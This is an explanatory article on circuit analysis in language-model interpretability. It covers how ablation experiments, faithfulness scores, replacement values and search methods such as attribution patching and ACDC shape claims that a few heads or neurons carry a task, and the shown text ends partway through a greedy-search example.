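# Minimal circuits and ablation curves: how few attention heads and neurons carry a language model's task

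## What a circuit is and what it means for a few components to carry a task

Circuit analysis is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by what its internal parts compute. Researchers pick one narrow task that a language model does well, switch off parts of the model, and measure how its score on the task changes. They call the set of parts that seems to perform the task a circuit. The main finding is often that a few dozen of the model's hundreds of attention heads, or hundreds of thousands of neurons, account for most of its accuracy. "Account for" can mean several things, and the same parts of a model can account for its accuracy in one sense but not in another.

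A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied IOI in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. A model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a raw score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. One can score IOI by accuracy or by the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

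### The model as a sum and as a graph

A transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, turns each token of the prompt into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name residual stream for this growing vector, which at any depth is simply the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*:

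r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i), with r(0) = e

Here r(i) is the stream after layer i, e is the embedding, and a(i) and m(i) are what the layer's attention and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) parts add to the stream. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream at the final token and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get the logits.

The attention part consists of heads that run in parallel. A head moves information between tokens. At each position, it computes a weight for every token up to that point, takes a weighted average of what it extracts from their streams, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. In IOI some head has to do this, because the stream at the last token initially contains only "to", and "Mary" is a dozen tokens back. Elhage and colleagues show that running each head alone and adding up the outputs is algebraically the same as the textbook description,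 which stacks the heads' results and multiplies them by one large matrix. Each head is therefore a separate term in a sum, so one can remove it individually.

The MLP part processes each token position separately. It expands the stream into a long list of hidden values, passes each through a nonlinear function, and projects the list back down. Each hidden value is a neuron. An MLP layer's output splits into one term per neuron, just as an attention layer's output splits into one term per head. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) uses both splits to trace how a model recalls facts.

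All later components read from the same sum, so each receives a little of what every earlier component wrote. The model can therefore be drawn as a graph whose nodes are components, with an edge from each component to any later one that takes its output as input. A circuit is a subgraph, made up of some of the nodes or some of the edges. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, typically takes attention heads and whole MLP layers as nodes. Arora and colleagues use individual neurons and count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. A figure such as "one percent of the model" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted.

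Researchers also disagree on whether a circuit has to be minimal. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, define it as the minimal subgraph that reproduces the model's behaviour on the task. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that much of the literature tests only whether a set of components is sufficient, without claiming it is the smallest. When a paper does not specify, it is probably safer to assume only that its circuit is sufficient.

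### Ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the current prompt, such as zero, an average, or its output on another prompt. Later components then run as usual on the altered stream, so the change in score includes both the direct loss of what the component wrote and the effect of any changes in what later components do. Ablating an edge sends the replacement value only to the component at the receiving end, while all the others still get the real one.

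Researchers can test a candidate circuit by ablating it and leaving the rest of the model intact, or by ablating everything else and leaving only the circuit. Wang and colleagues use the second test to define what it means for a circuit to perform a task. They take the circuit's answer to a prompt to be the model's output when every node outside the circuit is ablated.

### Necessity, sufficiency and share in one invented model

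The claim that a few components account for most of the accuracy may mean that accuracy collapses without them (necessity), that it survives when only they are left (sufficiency), or that they supply most of the sum from which the model computes its answer (share). Heimersheim and Nanda stress that necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. A small invented model illustrates why, and how share can differ from both.

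Suppose the model has to choose between two names, so that guessing gives 50%. Component C works out which name is the right one. Components A and B both read what C has written, and each of them can deliver the answer to the output without the other. The model's remaining components hardly matter. Ablation experiments give these results:

| What stays intact | Accuracy | Accuracy rescaled (chance = 0, full model = 1) |
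|---|---|---|
| Everything | 96% | 1 |
| Everything except A | 95% | 0.98 |
| Everything except B | 95% | 0.98 |
| Everything except A and B | 50% | 0 |
| Everything except C | 50% | 0 |
| Only A and C | 94% | 0.96 |

**Necessity** is a property of a set of components, and it depends on which other components are still running. Removing one component at a time shows that C is essential, while removing A or B alone lowers the score by only one point. A and B then look about as dispensable as the hundreds of components that do nothing for the task, but removing both reduces the model's performance to chance.

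Removing a single component can also have almost no effect because many components each contribute a little. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, prompts in which example sentences carry arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", and asked it to label a new sentence. They scored it by the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats (at a margin of 2 nats, the right label is about seven times as probable as the wrong one). About ninety heads, which they call readers, attend from the end of the prompt to examples of the same class and copy their labels. Ablating any single reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats. Ablating twenty readers together lowered it by 0.74 nats, while ablating twenty random heads from the same layers made practically no difference. These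 results could be explained by each reader adding a small amount to the margin, without any reader compensating for the loss of another.

**Sufficiency.** The last row of the table is the keep-only experiment. A and C without the rest of the model reach 94%, and the usual way to report this is as faithfulness, which Mueller and colleagues define as

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

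In this formula, C stands for the circuit under test, and the function m is the score averaged over the task's prompts. The full model's score is m(M), the score with everything outside the circuit ablated is m(C), and the score with every component ablated is m(∅). The result is 0 if the circuit scores the same as the fully ablated model and 1 if it scores the same as the full model. For the set of A and C, it is (94 − 50) / (96 − 50) = 44/46, or about 0.96. Subtracting m(∅) corrects for accuracy that comes from guessing. Component C on its own would still score 50% by guessing, which would be 52% of the full model's accuracy in a plain ratio.

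Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components push against the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out can outperform the full model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in the very small model Pythia-70m. Whether a score this high is good depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers use faithfulness both to find components that raise performance and to find everything that affects it in either direction. For the second purpose, 3.48 is a poor result because it is far from 1.

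The smallest sufficient set in the invented model is A and C. B and C would also work, so which pair a search returns may depend only on a one-point difference in a score. The model actually uses A, B and C. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe this pattern using logic gates in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. In an AND gate, the receiving component needs all its inputs, in an OR gate it needs any one of them, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes its own part. They derive that the smallest set of edges with the best possible faithfulness contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge from each OR gate. A search for the smallest sufficient set will therefore drop B by design, so B's absence from the result is not evidence that the model doesn't use it.

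Testing both directions does not catch the omission of B. Arora and colleagues compute faithfulness, and then the same ratio with the circuit ablated and the rest of the model kept, so a perfect circuit scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. A and C score 0.96 and 0. The second score is 0 even though B is kept, because B is useless without C. Comparing the model and the circuit after a partial removal does expose B. With A removed, the full model's accuracy is 95%, but the circuit's is 50% because only C remains. The model must therefore have something that the circuit lacks.

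"Sufficient" also has a looser sense, which comes from experiments that copy a component's output from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". If the model runs on random words and the neuron's output from the intact run is pasted in, the model still produces "Prize", because the pasted value already contains the result of the head's work. In the keep-only experiment, the neuron has to compute its output from its inputs, so it would fail without the head. Similarly, in the A-B-C model, A would count as sufficient by itself if its intact output were pasted in, and C would be left out of the account. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) measures something close to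 this looser kind of sufficiency, on the grounds that "everything outside the circuit" is hard to define when the circuit is one component. That is a fair reason, but the resulting claim is weaker than the one a high faithfulness score would support.

**Share.** Because the final stream is a sum, one can ask how much each term contributed to the answer. Researchers call this direct logit attribution. Let w be the direction in the stream that raises the right answer's logit relative to the wrong one's, and ρ the factor by which the model rescales the stream before computing logits. Gao and Gao then write the margin as

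margin = (w·e + Σ w·a + Σ w·m) / ρ

where the first sum runs over the outputs of all heads and the second over the outputs of all MLP layers. This is an identity, and their measured contributions added up to the model's own margin to within 0.05 nats on average.

Accuracy can't be divided among components this way, so the A-B-C model needs a logit difference. Say it averages 4.0, of which A writes 2.0, B writes 1.8, C writes nothing and the rest of the model writes 0.2. A and B then supply 95% of the answer and C supplies none, although C is the only component whose removal alone makes the model fail. C gets no share because it affects the answer only through A and B, which read its output, and this method credits only the last components to write. Accuracy barely moved when A was removed because the remaining difference of about 2.0 was still enough to put the right name first on nearly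 every prompt. The two routes would therefore look like an ADDER gate when scored by logit difference, since removing either one would lose about half of it, but they look like an OR gate when scored by accuracy.

In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao find the same gap between writing the answer and being its source. On prompts with twelve examples, the margin was 0.68 nats. Attention in the last six layers wrote 0.66 nats, attention in the nine layers before them, which contain most of the readers, wrote 0.14, and the late MLP layers subtracted 0.11. Flipping the classes changed the margin by 1.33 nats. Fourteen heads wrote half of this change, and 46 heads wrote 80% of it. The readers themselves wrote 0.36 nats, a little over a quarter. But on another set of prompts, replacing the outputs of twenty readers with their outputs from a counterfactual prompt reproduced 60% of the difference between the two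 prompts, because later heads and MLP layers pick up what the readers write and pass it on.

A large share doesn't guarantee that the heads are necessary either. Gao and Gao predicted that ablating the seven heads with the largest direct contributions in the last layers would remove 0.3 to 0.5 nats of the margin. It removed 0.16, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.56 to a gain of 0.24, and they consider this weak support at best. So "fourteen heads carry half" describes which heads write to the output, but doesn't predict how the model would score without those heads or with only those heads.

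## Choosing the task data, the score, the units and the replacement value

Before searching for a circuit, researchers have to choose the prompts, the score, what counts as one component, and the value that replaces an ablated output. All four choices affect the circuit's size. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) defines a task as a distribution over prompts, a rule that fixes the right answer to each prompt, and a measure of success, and evaluates a circuit only with a stated way of ablating the rest of the model. Under this definition, two groups that score IOI differently are studying different tasks, so their circuits can differ in size even if neither group made a mistake.

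### Prompts

Circuit researchers mostly generate prompts from templates. Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates for IOI and filled them with names in two orders. The right name comes first in the ABBA order, as in the prompt about Mary and John, and second in the BABA order. Each counterfactual prompt uses the same template as the original but with three unrelated names, so that no name is the right answer. Because the two prompts differ only in their names, a researcher can replace a head's output at any position with its output at the same position on the counterfactual prompt, and attribute the change in score to the names.

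Many tasks do not allow this. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that researchers have to invent the counterfactual for each new task, and that a good pairing may not exist for more general behaviours. With varied text, the researcher then has to use a replacement value that needs no pairs. A circuit found with templates may also fit the template rather than the task.

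Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this risk in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, two- and three-number addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the model is given a list such as "the medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must output what a given box contains. Variants of a task share the rule for the right answer but differ in wording, number of items or vocabulary. For each variant, they ranked edges by attribution score on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% as the circuit. They measured the circuit's faithfulness on 200 new prompts from the same variant and on 200 from another. They counted a transfer as failed only if the imported circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than resampling the test prompts could explain.

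Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. The scores below are from four of these pairs.

| Model and task | Tested on | Circuit found on the same variant | Circuit found on the other variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | People's names | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| | "Person X" and "Person Y" | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | ABBA order | 0.59 | 0.55 |
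| | BABA order | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, entity binding | Question about the first of eight items | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| | Question about the eighth item | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| GPT-2 small, repeated sequence | Shorter pattern | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| | Longer pattern | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The value falls from 0.93 to 0.27 when only the item the question asks about changes. The 1.22 in the row above counts as a successful transfer because the criterion rejects only values that are too low, although 1.22 is also well away from 1.

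Rai and colleagues take the seven pairs that failed both ways as their best evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for the same task. This is reasonable, but with a cut-off fixed at 5%, the edges needed for the other variant may have ranked just below it. The overlap between circuits does not show which explanation is right. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, where 1 means identical sets of edges. But two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant overlapped by only 0.58.

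*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to rely on overlap. The models had to copy a token from earlier in a random sequence, and the experiments varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. Across 75 circuits from five Pythia models, circuits found on rarer tokens were consistently larger and contained different edges. But the edges specific to one frequency band also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. So the choice of vocabulary can change the measured size of a circuit without any sign that the model computes the answer differently.

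A high score on varied prompts can't show that a circuit is a single mechanism, because the circuit may combine separate ones. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit that Rai and colleagues found for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit with the same number of edges, found on a half-and-half mixture of the two tasks, scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Most of its edges came from one or the other of the two separate circuits. The model has about a million edges, so a 5% circuit contains about 50,000, which is apparently enough for two unrelated tasks. This did not happen every time, since with a cruder attribution method the mixed circuit scored 0.71 and 0.08 on the same two tasks. Searching on one prompt variant and reporting the score on several others is more informative than searching on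 a mixture.

### The score

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 on every IOI prompt, and an ablation reduces it to 0.5 on every prompt. Accuracy, the share of prompts on which the right name has the higher logit, stays at 100%, but only 14% of the logit difference is left. If the two names have almost all the probability, the probability of the right one drops from 97% to 62%. The KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, rises from 0 to 0.36 nats.

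**Accuracy** therefore changes little as long as the model starts with a large margin. A search that has to preserve 95% of the accuracy can keep removing components long after a search that has to preserve 95% of the logit difference has stopped, so it returns a smaller circuit. If margins varied across prompts, the same loss of 3.0 would flip the answer on every prompt that started below 3.0, and the drop in accuracy would depend on how many such prompts the dataset contains. The main argument for accuracy is that it measures what most readers care about, but a paper has to state whether the right token must beat one wrong answer, a short list, or the entire vocabulary.

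**Logit difference** shows partial losses that accuracy misses, and it can be split into contributions from individual components. But it requires choosing a wrong answer, and it leaves out all other tokens. If an ablation lowers the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, the difference stays at 3.5 even if the model would now continue with "the". *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studies how models close brackets in code, uses only the logit of the right token. This avoids choosing a wrong answer, but adding the same amount to every logit would raise the score without changing any probabilities.

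**Probability** takes all competing tokens into account, but it saturates. Doubling the logit difference from 3.5 to 7 raises the probability of the right name only from 97% to 99.9%, so components with a large effect on the logits can look unimportant on prompts where the model is confident.

**KL divergence from the full model** compares the probabilities of all tokens and needs no right answer, so it can be used on ordinary text. The circuit has to reproduce even the model's mistakes and is penalised for outperforming the model, so this score does not suit a search for only the components that help. It is probably the most demanding of the four. Makou and colleagues searched with KL divergence, and in the three largest Pythia models their circuits kept 79–99% of the accuracy while the divergence was still about 0.3 to 0.5.

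### Units

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. The number of edges depends on how one counts them. Every head can read from the embedding and from the 13 components (12 heads and an MLP) of each earlier layer, which gives 10,440 connections into heads. A head uses what it reads as a query and a key, which together determine where it attends, and as a value, which determines what it copies. Counting these three inputs separately gives 31,320 edges into heads. Another 1,014 edges lead into MLP layers and 157 into the output, for a total of 32,491, the figure that Rai and colleagues use. With one input per head, the total would be 11,611, and the same circuit would be a different percentage of the model.

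A percentage of edges can't be converted into a percentage of heads. Connecting each of the model's 144 heads to one input and one output takes 288 edges, so a circuit with under 1% of the edges can include every head. Keeping a head with all its outgoing connections means keeping 409 edges if it is in the first layer but only two if it is in the last, so a circuit with 5% of the heads may have thousands of edges.

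Heads take less work to test than edges because there are few enough of them to ablate one by one, and a claim about a head is easy to check. A circuit made of edges is more specific because it also shows which later components need each head's output. Using edges usually makes the circuit look smaller as a fraction of the model, but it also makes the test harder, since every connection outside the circuit is removed. To measure how much harder, Makou and colleagues scored the same circuits twice, once keeping only the selected edges and once keeping every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. The second method gave accuracies up to 85 percentage points higher.

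Some studies count only part of the model. *Failure by Interference* searched only the attention heads and kept all MLP layers intact to save computation, after faster approximate methods had failed to produce circuits with reasonable faithfulness. Heads found this way have been shown to suffice only with every MLP layer running. Studies that include the MLPs can count whole layers or single neurons, and can take a neuron's activation or the layer's output as the unit. These choices also affect how small the circuit looks.

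Heads can also be counted separately at each token position. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so a 15-token IOI prompt gives 2,160 combinations of head and position. A head that matters only at the last token is 0.7% of the heads but 0.05% of the combinations. Separating positions allows a more precise hypothesis, such as that a head works only at the second mention of "John". But it requires prompts in which the positions line up, so it is hard to use on varied text. Makou and colleagues make one decision per edge for all positions, and note that their results do not cover specialisation by position.

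### Replacement values

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement value lowers the score. The first is deletion, the loss of the component's information about the prompt, which the experiment is supposed to measure. The second, which they call spoofing, is damage caused by the new value itself. Later components may process the prompt as if it were a different one, or may receive a combination of inputs that never occurred in training.

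Their remedy is optimal ablation, which replaces the output of component A with the constant a* that hurts the model least:

a* = argmin over a of E[ L( M(X, A = a), M(X) ) ]

Here M(X) is the full model's output on prompt X, M(X, A = a) is its output when A is fixed at a, L is the loss (KL divergence in their experiments), and E is the average over the task's prompts. They start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than a*, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the expected losses of constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member.

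Li and Janson ablated GPT-2 small's heads and MLP layers one at a time on the IOI task. The last column gives the loss under the optimised constant as a share of the loss under each alternative, for the median component.

| Replacement value | What it removes | What it can add | Optimised constant's loss, relative to this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything, including what is the same on every prompt | A value that later layers may never have received | 11% |
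| Mean over the task's prompts | What varies from prompt to prompt | A blend that no actual prompt produces | 33% |
| Output on a random prompt from the task | What the component knew about this prompt | Facts about the other prompt | 18% |
| Output on the paired counterfactual prompt | Only what differs within the pair | The counterfactual's details, such as its names | 89% |
| Optimised constant | What the component knew about this prompt | Possibly facts about the task as a whole | 100% |

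Zero ablation thus causes about nine times the loss of the optimised constant, and Li and Janson attribute the entire excess to spoofing. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note, however, that some of what a component writes is the same on every prompt of a task, such as the information that a name should come next. Zero ablation removes this information, while averages and resampled outputs preserve it. Miller et al. recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides to output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should only choose between the names. On this view, part of the nine-fold difference comes from deleting information that the model uses.

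Miller and colleagues show that the required circuit depends on the replacement value, using a model whose algorithm they know. The model was built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a small program into the weights of a transformer, and it computes the share of x's so far in a string. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling leaves them intact and the circuit can omit the edge. Zero ablation removes them, so the circuit needs the edge. An earlier evaluation compared the output of three search methods, all of which ablate by resampling, with the circuit required under zero ablation, and found that they missed part of it. When Miller and colleagues redefined the reference circuit for resampling and had all three methods ablate edges, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

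The effect of the replacement value also depends on the prompts. With a narrower template, more of the model's computation is the same on every prompt, so a mean or resampled output preserves more of it. Circuits found on narrow templates should therefore be smaller, partly because the replacement values supply results that the circuit would otherwise have to compute.

Replacing activations with zeros can cause large and erratic damage. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which studies how models adapt to low-resource languages, repeated its tests of selected attention heads with zeros instead of means, and its keep-only scores became more variable. In a three-billion-parameter Llama model, a comparison set labelled "Near-zero" had the highest keep-only accuracy on several languages, ahead of the proposed circuit, although removing that set did much less harm than removing the circuit. A bad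 replacement value can therefore also make the wrong set of heads score highest.

Resampling keeps each value realistic but can push the model towards a particular wrong answer. Paired counterfactuals conflict less with the original prompt because they keep most of it the same. They also remove less information, since the replacement depends on the original prompt and may still contain something useful about it.

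The differences are just as large for whole circuits. Li and Janson searched for IOI circuits of 1,000 edges under each replacement value. The loss with optimised constants was 32% lower than with counterfactual outputs, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with random resampling. A circuit therefore needs fewer edges to reach a given loss if the rest of the model outputs well-chosen constants. They also compared their circuits with the one Wang and colleagues had assembled by hand. With optimised constants, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-made one, whereas under the other methods even circuits with fewer edges had losses 84–85% lower. They read this as support for optimal ablation, since the hand-made circuit rests on a close study of what its heads do, but this reading assumes that the hand-made circuit is about right.

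The optimised constant can't carry information about the individual prompt, but because it is fitted to the task, it can carry information about the task, including that a name comes next. Some of the low loss may therefore come from the fitting. Fitting also takes a lot of compute, because the best constants depend on which other components are ablated. Li and Janson train the constants together with the circuit. In their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues use less compute by fitting one constant per component in advance, for up to 1,000 steps, and stopping early when the loss on held-out prompts stops improving. Those constants are fitted with one component ablated at a time, while a keep-only test ablates nearly all components at once.

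### Re-testing three published circuits

Miller and colleagues list six ways in which ablation experiments vary:

- the size of the units, from whole layers down to neurons
- whether one ablates nodes, edges or entire paths from input to output
- the replacement value
- whether token positions count separately
- whether one destroys the signal in a normal run or restores it in a run on a counterfactual prompt
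- whether one ablates the circuit or everything outside it

One paper compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way. It then took three published circuits and changed the choices a few at a time.

Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference. They described the circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, but tested it by ablating heads and replacing their outputs with means. When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges instead, which matches the original claim most closely, the median score rose to well over 100%. Using resampled outputs instead of means lowered the scores, as did ablating at every token position. Some combinations of choices gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the means, and was higher for BABA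 prompts than for ABBA prompts.

Heimersheim and Janiak found the docstring circuit in a four-layer model without MLPs, which completes the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The original test resampled the outputs of heads. Resampling edges made the circuit look considerably worse, and ablating edges with means made it look better. Restricting the circuit to the positions given in its description lowered the scores a lot, which suggests that the model does significant computation at other positions.

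Nanda and colleagues located the part of Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Accuracy was 0% when every output outside this circuit was resampled from a prompt about a player of a different sport. Resampling every output in the entire model also gave 0%, while replacing them all with means gave about 33%, the rate for guessing. The resampled outputs push the model toward another sport, so the 0% does not show that the circuit lacks the information. Miller and colleagues add that the original aim was to find where recall happens, not a complete circuit.

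The score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Take two prompts on which the full model's logit differences are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Averaging the two ratios, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives substantially higher scores for their circuit. The second method's ratios can also become very large when the full model's difference is close to zero, and a few prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. Individual prompts varied widely under either method, so a score near 100% may be an average of prompts on which the circuit's difference far exceeds the full model's and prompts on which the circuit fails. Reporting the spread alongside the mean would reveal this.

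Later evaluations have responded to the 2024 result differently. Makou and colleagues score circuits on exactly the edges that the search selected. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) used zero ablation, then repeated its main experiments with means over counterfactual prompts, on the grounds that zero is an arbitrary value for a component. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models further so that a task runs through fewer edges, uses counterfactual outputs in every comparison. When it tested circuits with means instead, two of its circuits for the Docstring task, with 64 and 512 edges, had an accuracy of 0.00, while a 512-edge circuit in a different model still scored 0.92. The circuits whose scores dropped least under other rules were mostly those that kept most of the model's edges, so the scores of the smallest circuits probably depend most on the replacement value.

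## Ranking components and searching for the smallest set

Once researchers have fixed the task, the score, the units and the replacement value, every subset of components has a definite score. The smallest sufficient circuit is the smallest subset that scores high enough, but there are too many subsets to test them all. GPT-2 small's 144 heads alone have 2^144 subsets, or about 2 × 10^43. Even if the circuit is limited to ten heads, there are about 770 trillion ways to choose them, and testing a thousand per second would take roughly 24,000 years. Researchers therefore either rank components by individual score and keep the highest, or search step by step and accept a circuit that may not be the smallest.

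### How hard the search is in principle

An algorithm might still avoid checking every subset. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether an efficient one can exist for multi-layer perceptrons, with each neuron as a component. Their basic problem is to find a circuit within a given size limit that gives the same output as the network on one given input. They proved that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but no known algorithm finds one in a time that grows polynomially with the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is probably harder still, because even checking a circuit then requires a search for an input on which it fails.

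Finding the smallest sufficient circuit remains hard even when the network is shallow or the circuit is small. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, and Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of algorithm that only have to succeed most of the time. Counting the sufficient circuits is also intractable, so one generally can't calculate in advance how likely a search is to find one by chance.

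These are worst-case results about exact agreement, whereas circuit researchers accept some loss of score. They are relevant to neuron-level searches in language models, because transformers contain MLP layers, but they don't directly cover a search over 144 heads. A trained model could also have a structure that makes its circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far is against it.

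One of their positive results is that, for a small group of components, it is feasible to check whether a model's output stays the same when any few of them are removed, though the problem is intractable in general. In practice, a researcher who suspects that ten heads back each other up can test all 1,024 combinations.

### Ranking by ablation and by gradients

The most direct way to rank components is to ablate each one in turn, record the loss, and sort the components by it. For GPT-2 small, this takes 144 runs over the prompts to rank heads, or 32,491 to rank edges. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel.

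In the A-B-C model from the first section, C computes the right name and either A or B can deliver it. Ranking components by how much accuracy drops when each is removed puts A and B below C, because removing either one lowers accuracy by only one point. On a test set of 200 prompts, one point is two prompts, so an irrelevant component whose removal happens to make three more answers wrong ranks above both. A circuit built from the top of this list starts with C, and its accuracy stays at 50% until A or B is added, which may come after many irrelevant components.

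Ranking by logit difference avoids this mistake. Removing C lowers the difference by 3.8, removing A by 2.0 and removing B by 1.8, so all three rank above the rest. This works because A and B both always write to the output. If B wrote its answer only when A was missing, B would look useless under either score.

**Attribution patching** estimates all these effects at once instead of measuring them. Let a be a component's output on the prompt, a′ its replacement value (usually its output on the counterfactual prompt), and m the score. The estimated change in score from ablating the component is

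(a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

The derivative measures how fast the score changes as the output changes, and the formula multiplies it by how far the output would move. For an edge, the formula uses the derivative with respect to the receiving component's input x, which gives (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂x. One run on the prompt, one on the counterfactual and one backward pass (the procedure that computes gradients in training) give the values for every component or edge, replacing 32,491 ablation runs.

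The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly, which restricts the choice of score. Accuracy doesn't work, because it is flat almost everywhere and jumps when an answer flips. KL divergence from the full model doesn't work either if the gradient is taken on the full model, where the divergence is at its minimum of zero. Every derivative is zero there, so every component gets an estimated effect of zero. Probability has a usable gradient, but it is small when the model is confident.

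**Integrated gradients** reduce the error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) applied this to edges in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, and their method is known as EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). With e and e′ as the embeddings of the prompt and the counterfactual, and n steps, an edge's score is

(a′ − a) · (1/n) Σ ∂m/∂x, with the k-th derivative taken at the input e′ + (k/n)(e − e′), for k = 1 to n

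Each step needs its own forward and backward pass, so five steps cost about five times as much as attribution patching.

The A-B-C model shows the size of the error for a prompt with a logit difference of 4.0, scored by the probability of the right name. This example assumes that A and B respond linearly to C and that the two names share all the probability.

| Component | Actual drop when ablated alone | Estimate from one gradient | Estimate from five gradients |
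|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| A | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

The single gradient underestimates C's effect by a factor of six, because the probability is nearly saturated at a difference of 4.0. Five gradients give a much closer estimate for C, but they overestimate the effect of removing A or B alone, because the intermediate points weaken both routes together. This error helps in finding redundant components, since the scores for A and B reflect what each can do when the other is failing. However, it also means that a high EAP-IG score isn't a prediction of the effect of ablating that edge alone.

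**RelP** (relevance patching), which Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2025, still uses one backward pass but changes the model it runs on. It replaces the nonlinear steps with linear ones that give the same output on the given prompt. For instance, it treats the factor that rescales the stream as a constant, and a neuron's activation as a fixed multiple of its input. The backward pass then carries a component's contribution through these steps without the misleading local slopes. RelP takes about as much compute as attribution patching, but it needs a suitable rule for each kind of layer, which someone has to choose. The rules can also hide real effects. For example, if a rule holds the attention weights constant, a component's score leaves out any effect it has by changing where a later head attends.

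All these methods rank components, so the researcher still has to decide how many to keep and then test them together. The highest-scoring edges may not form a connected path from the input to the output.

**Attention patterns** come from a single ordinary run, but they are better used to explain what a head does after ablation has shown that it matters. An attention weight shows only how much a head reads from a token, and the head's effect also depends on what it extracts there and writes to the stream. For IOI, one could rank heads by how much they attend from the last token to "Mary". Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that attend to the right name but lower its logit, and this ranking would put them near the top. It would miss other important heads that attend to the second "John" instead, and whose output reduces later heads' attention to that name.

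### Removing edges in sequence and learning a mask

A step-by-step search tests each removal with the earlier removals still in place. The standard example is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each component, it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the edge's value with the value from a counterfactual prompt, and measures the KL divergence from the full model. ACDC leaves the edge out for the rest of the search if the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, and restores it otherwise. On GPT-2 small, the search can take up to 32,491 tests, which must run largely in sequence because each depends on earlier results.

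A greedy search of this kind handles redundancy differently from a ranking. Suppose it visits the components of the A-B-C model and may remove any of them as long as accuracy stays at 90% or above:

1. If it visits A first, accuracy is 95% without A, so A goes.
2. Removing B now lowers accuracy to 50%, so B stays.
3. Removing C also gives 50%, so C stays.
4. The remaining components hardly matter and all go, which leaves B and C.

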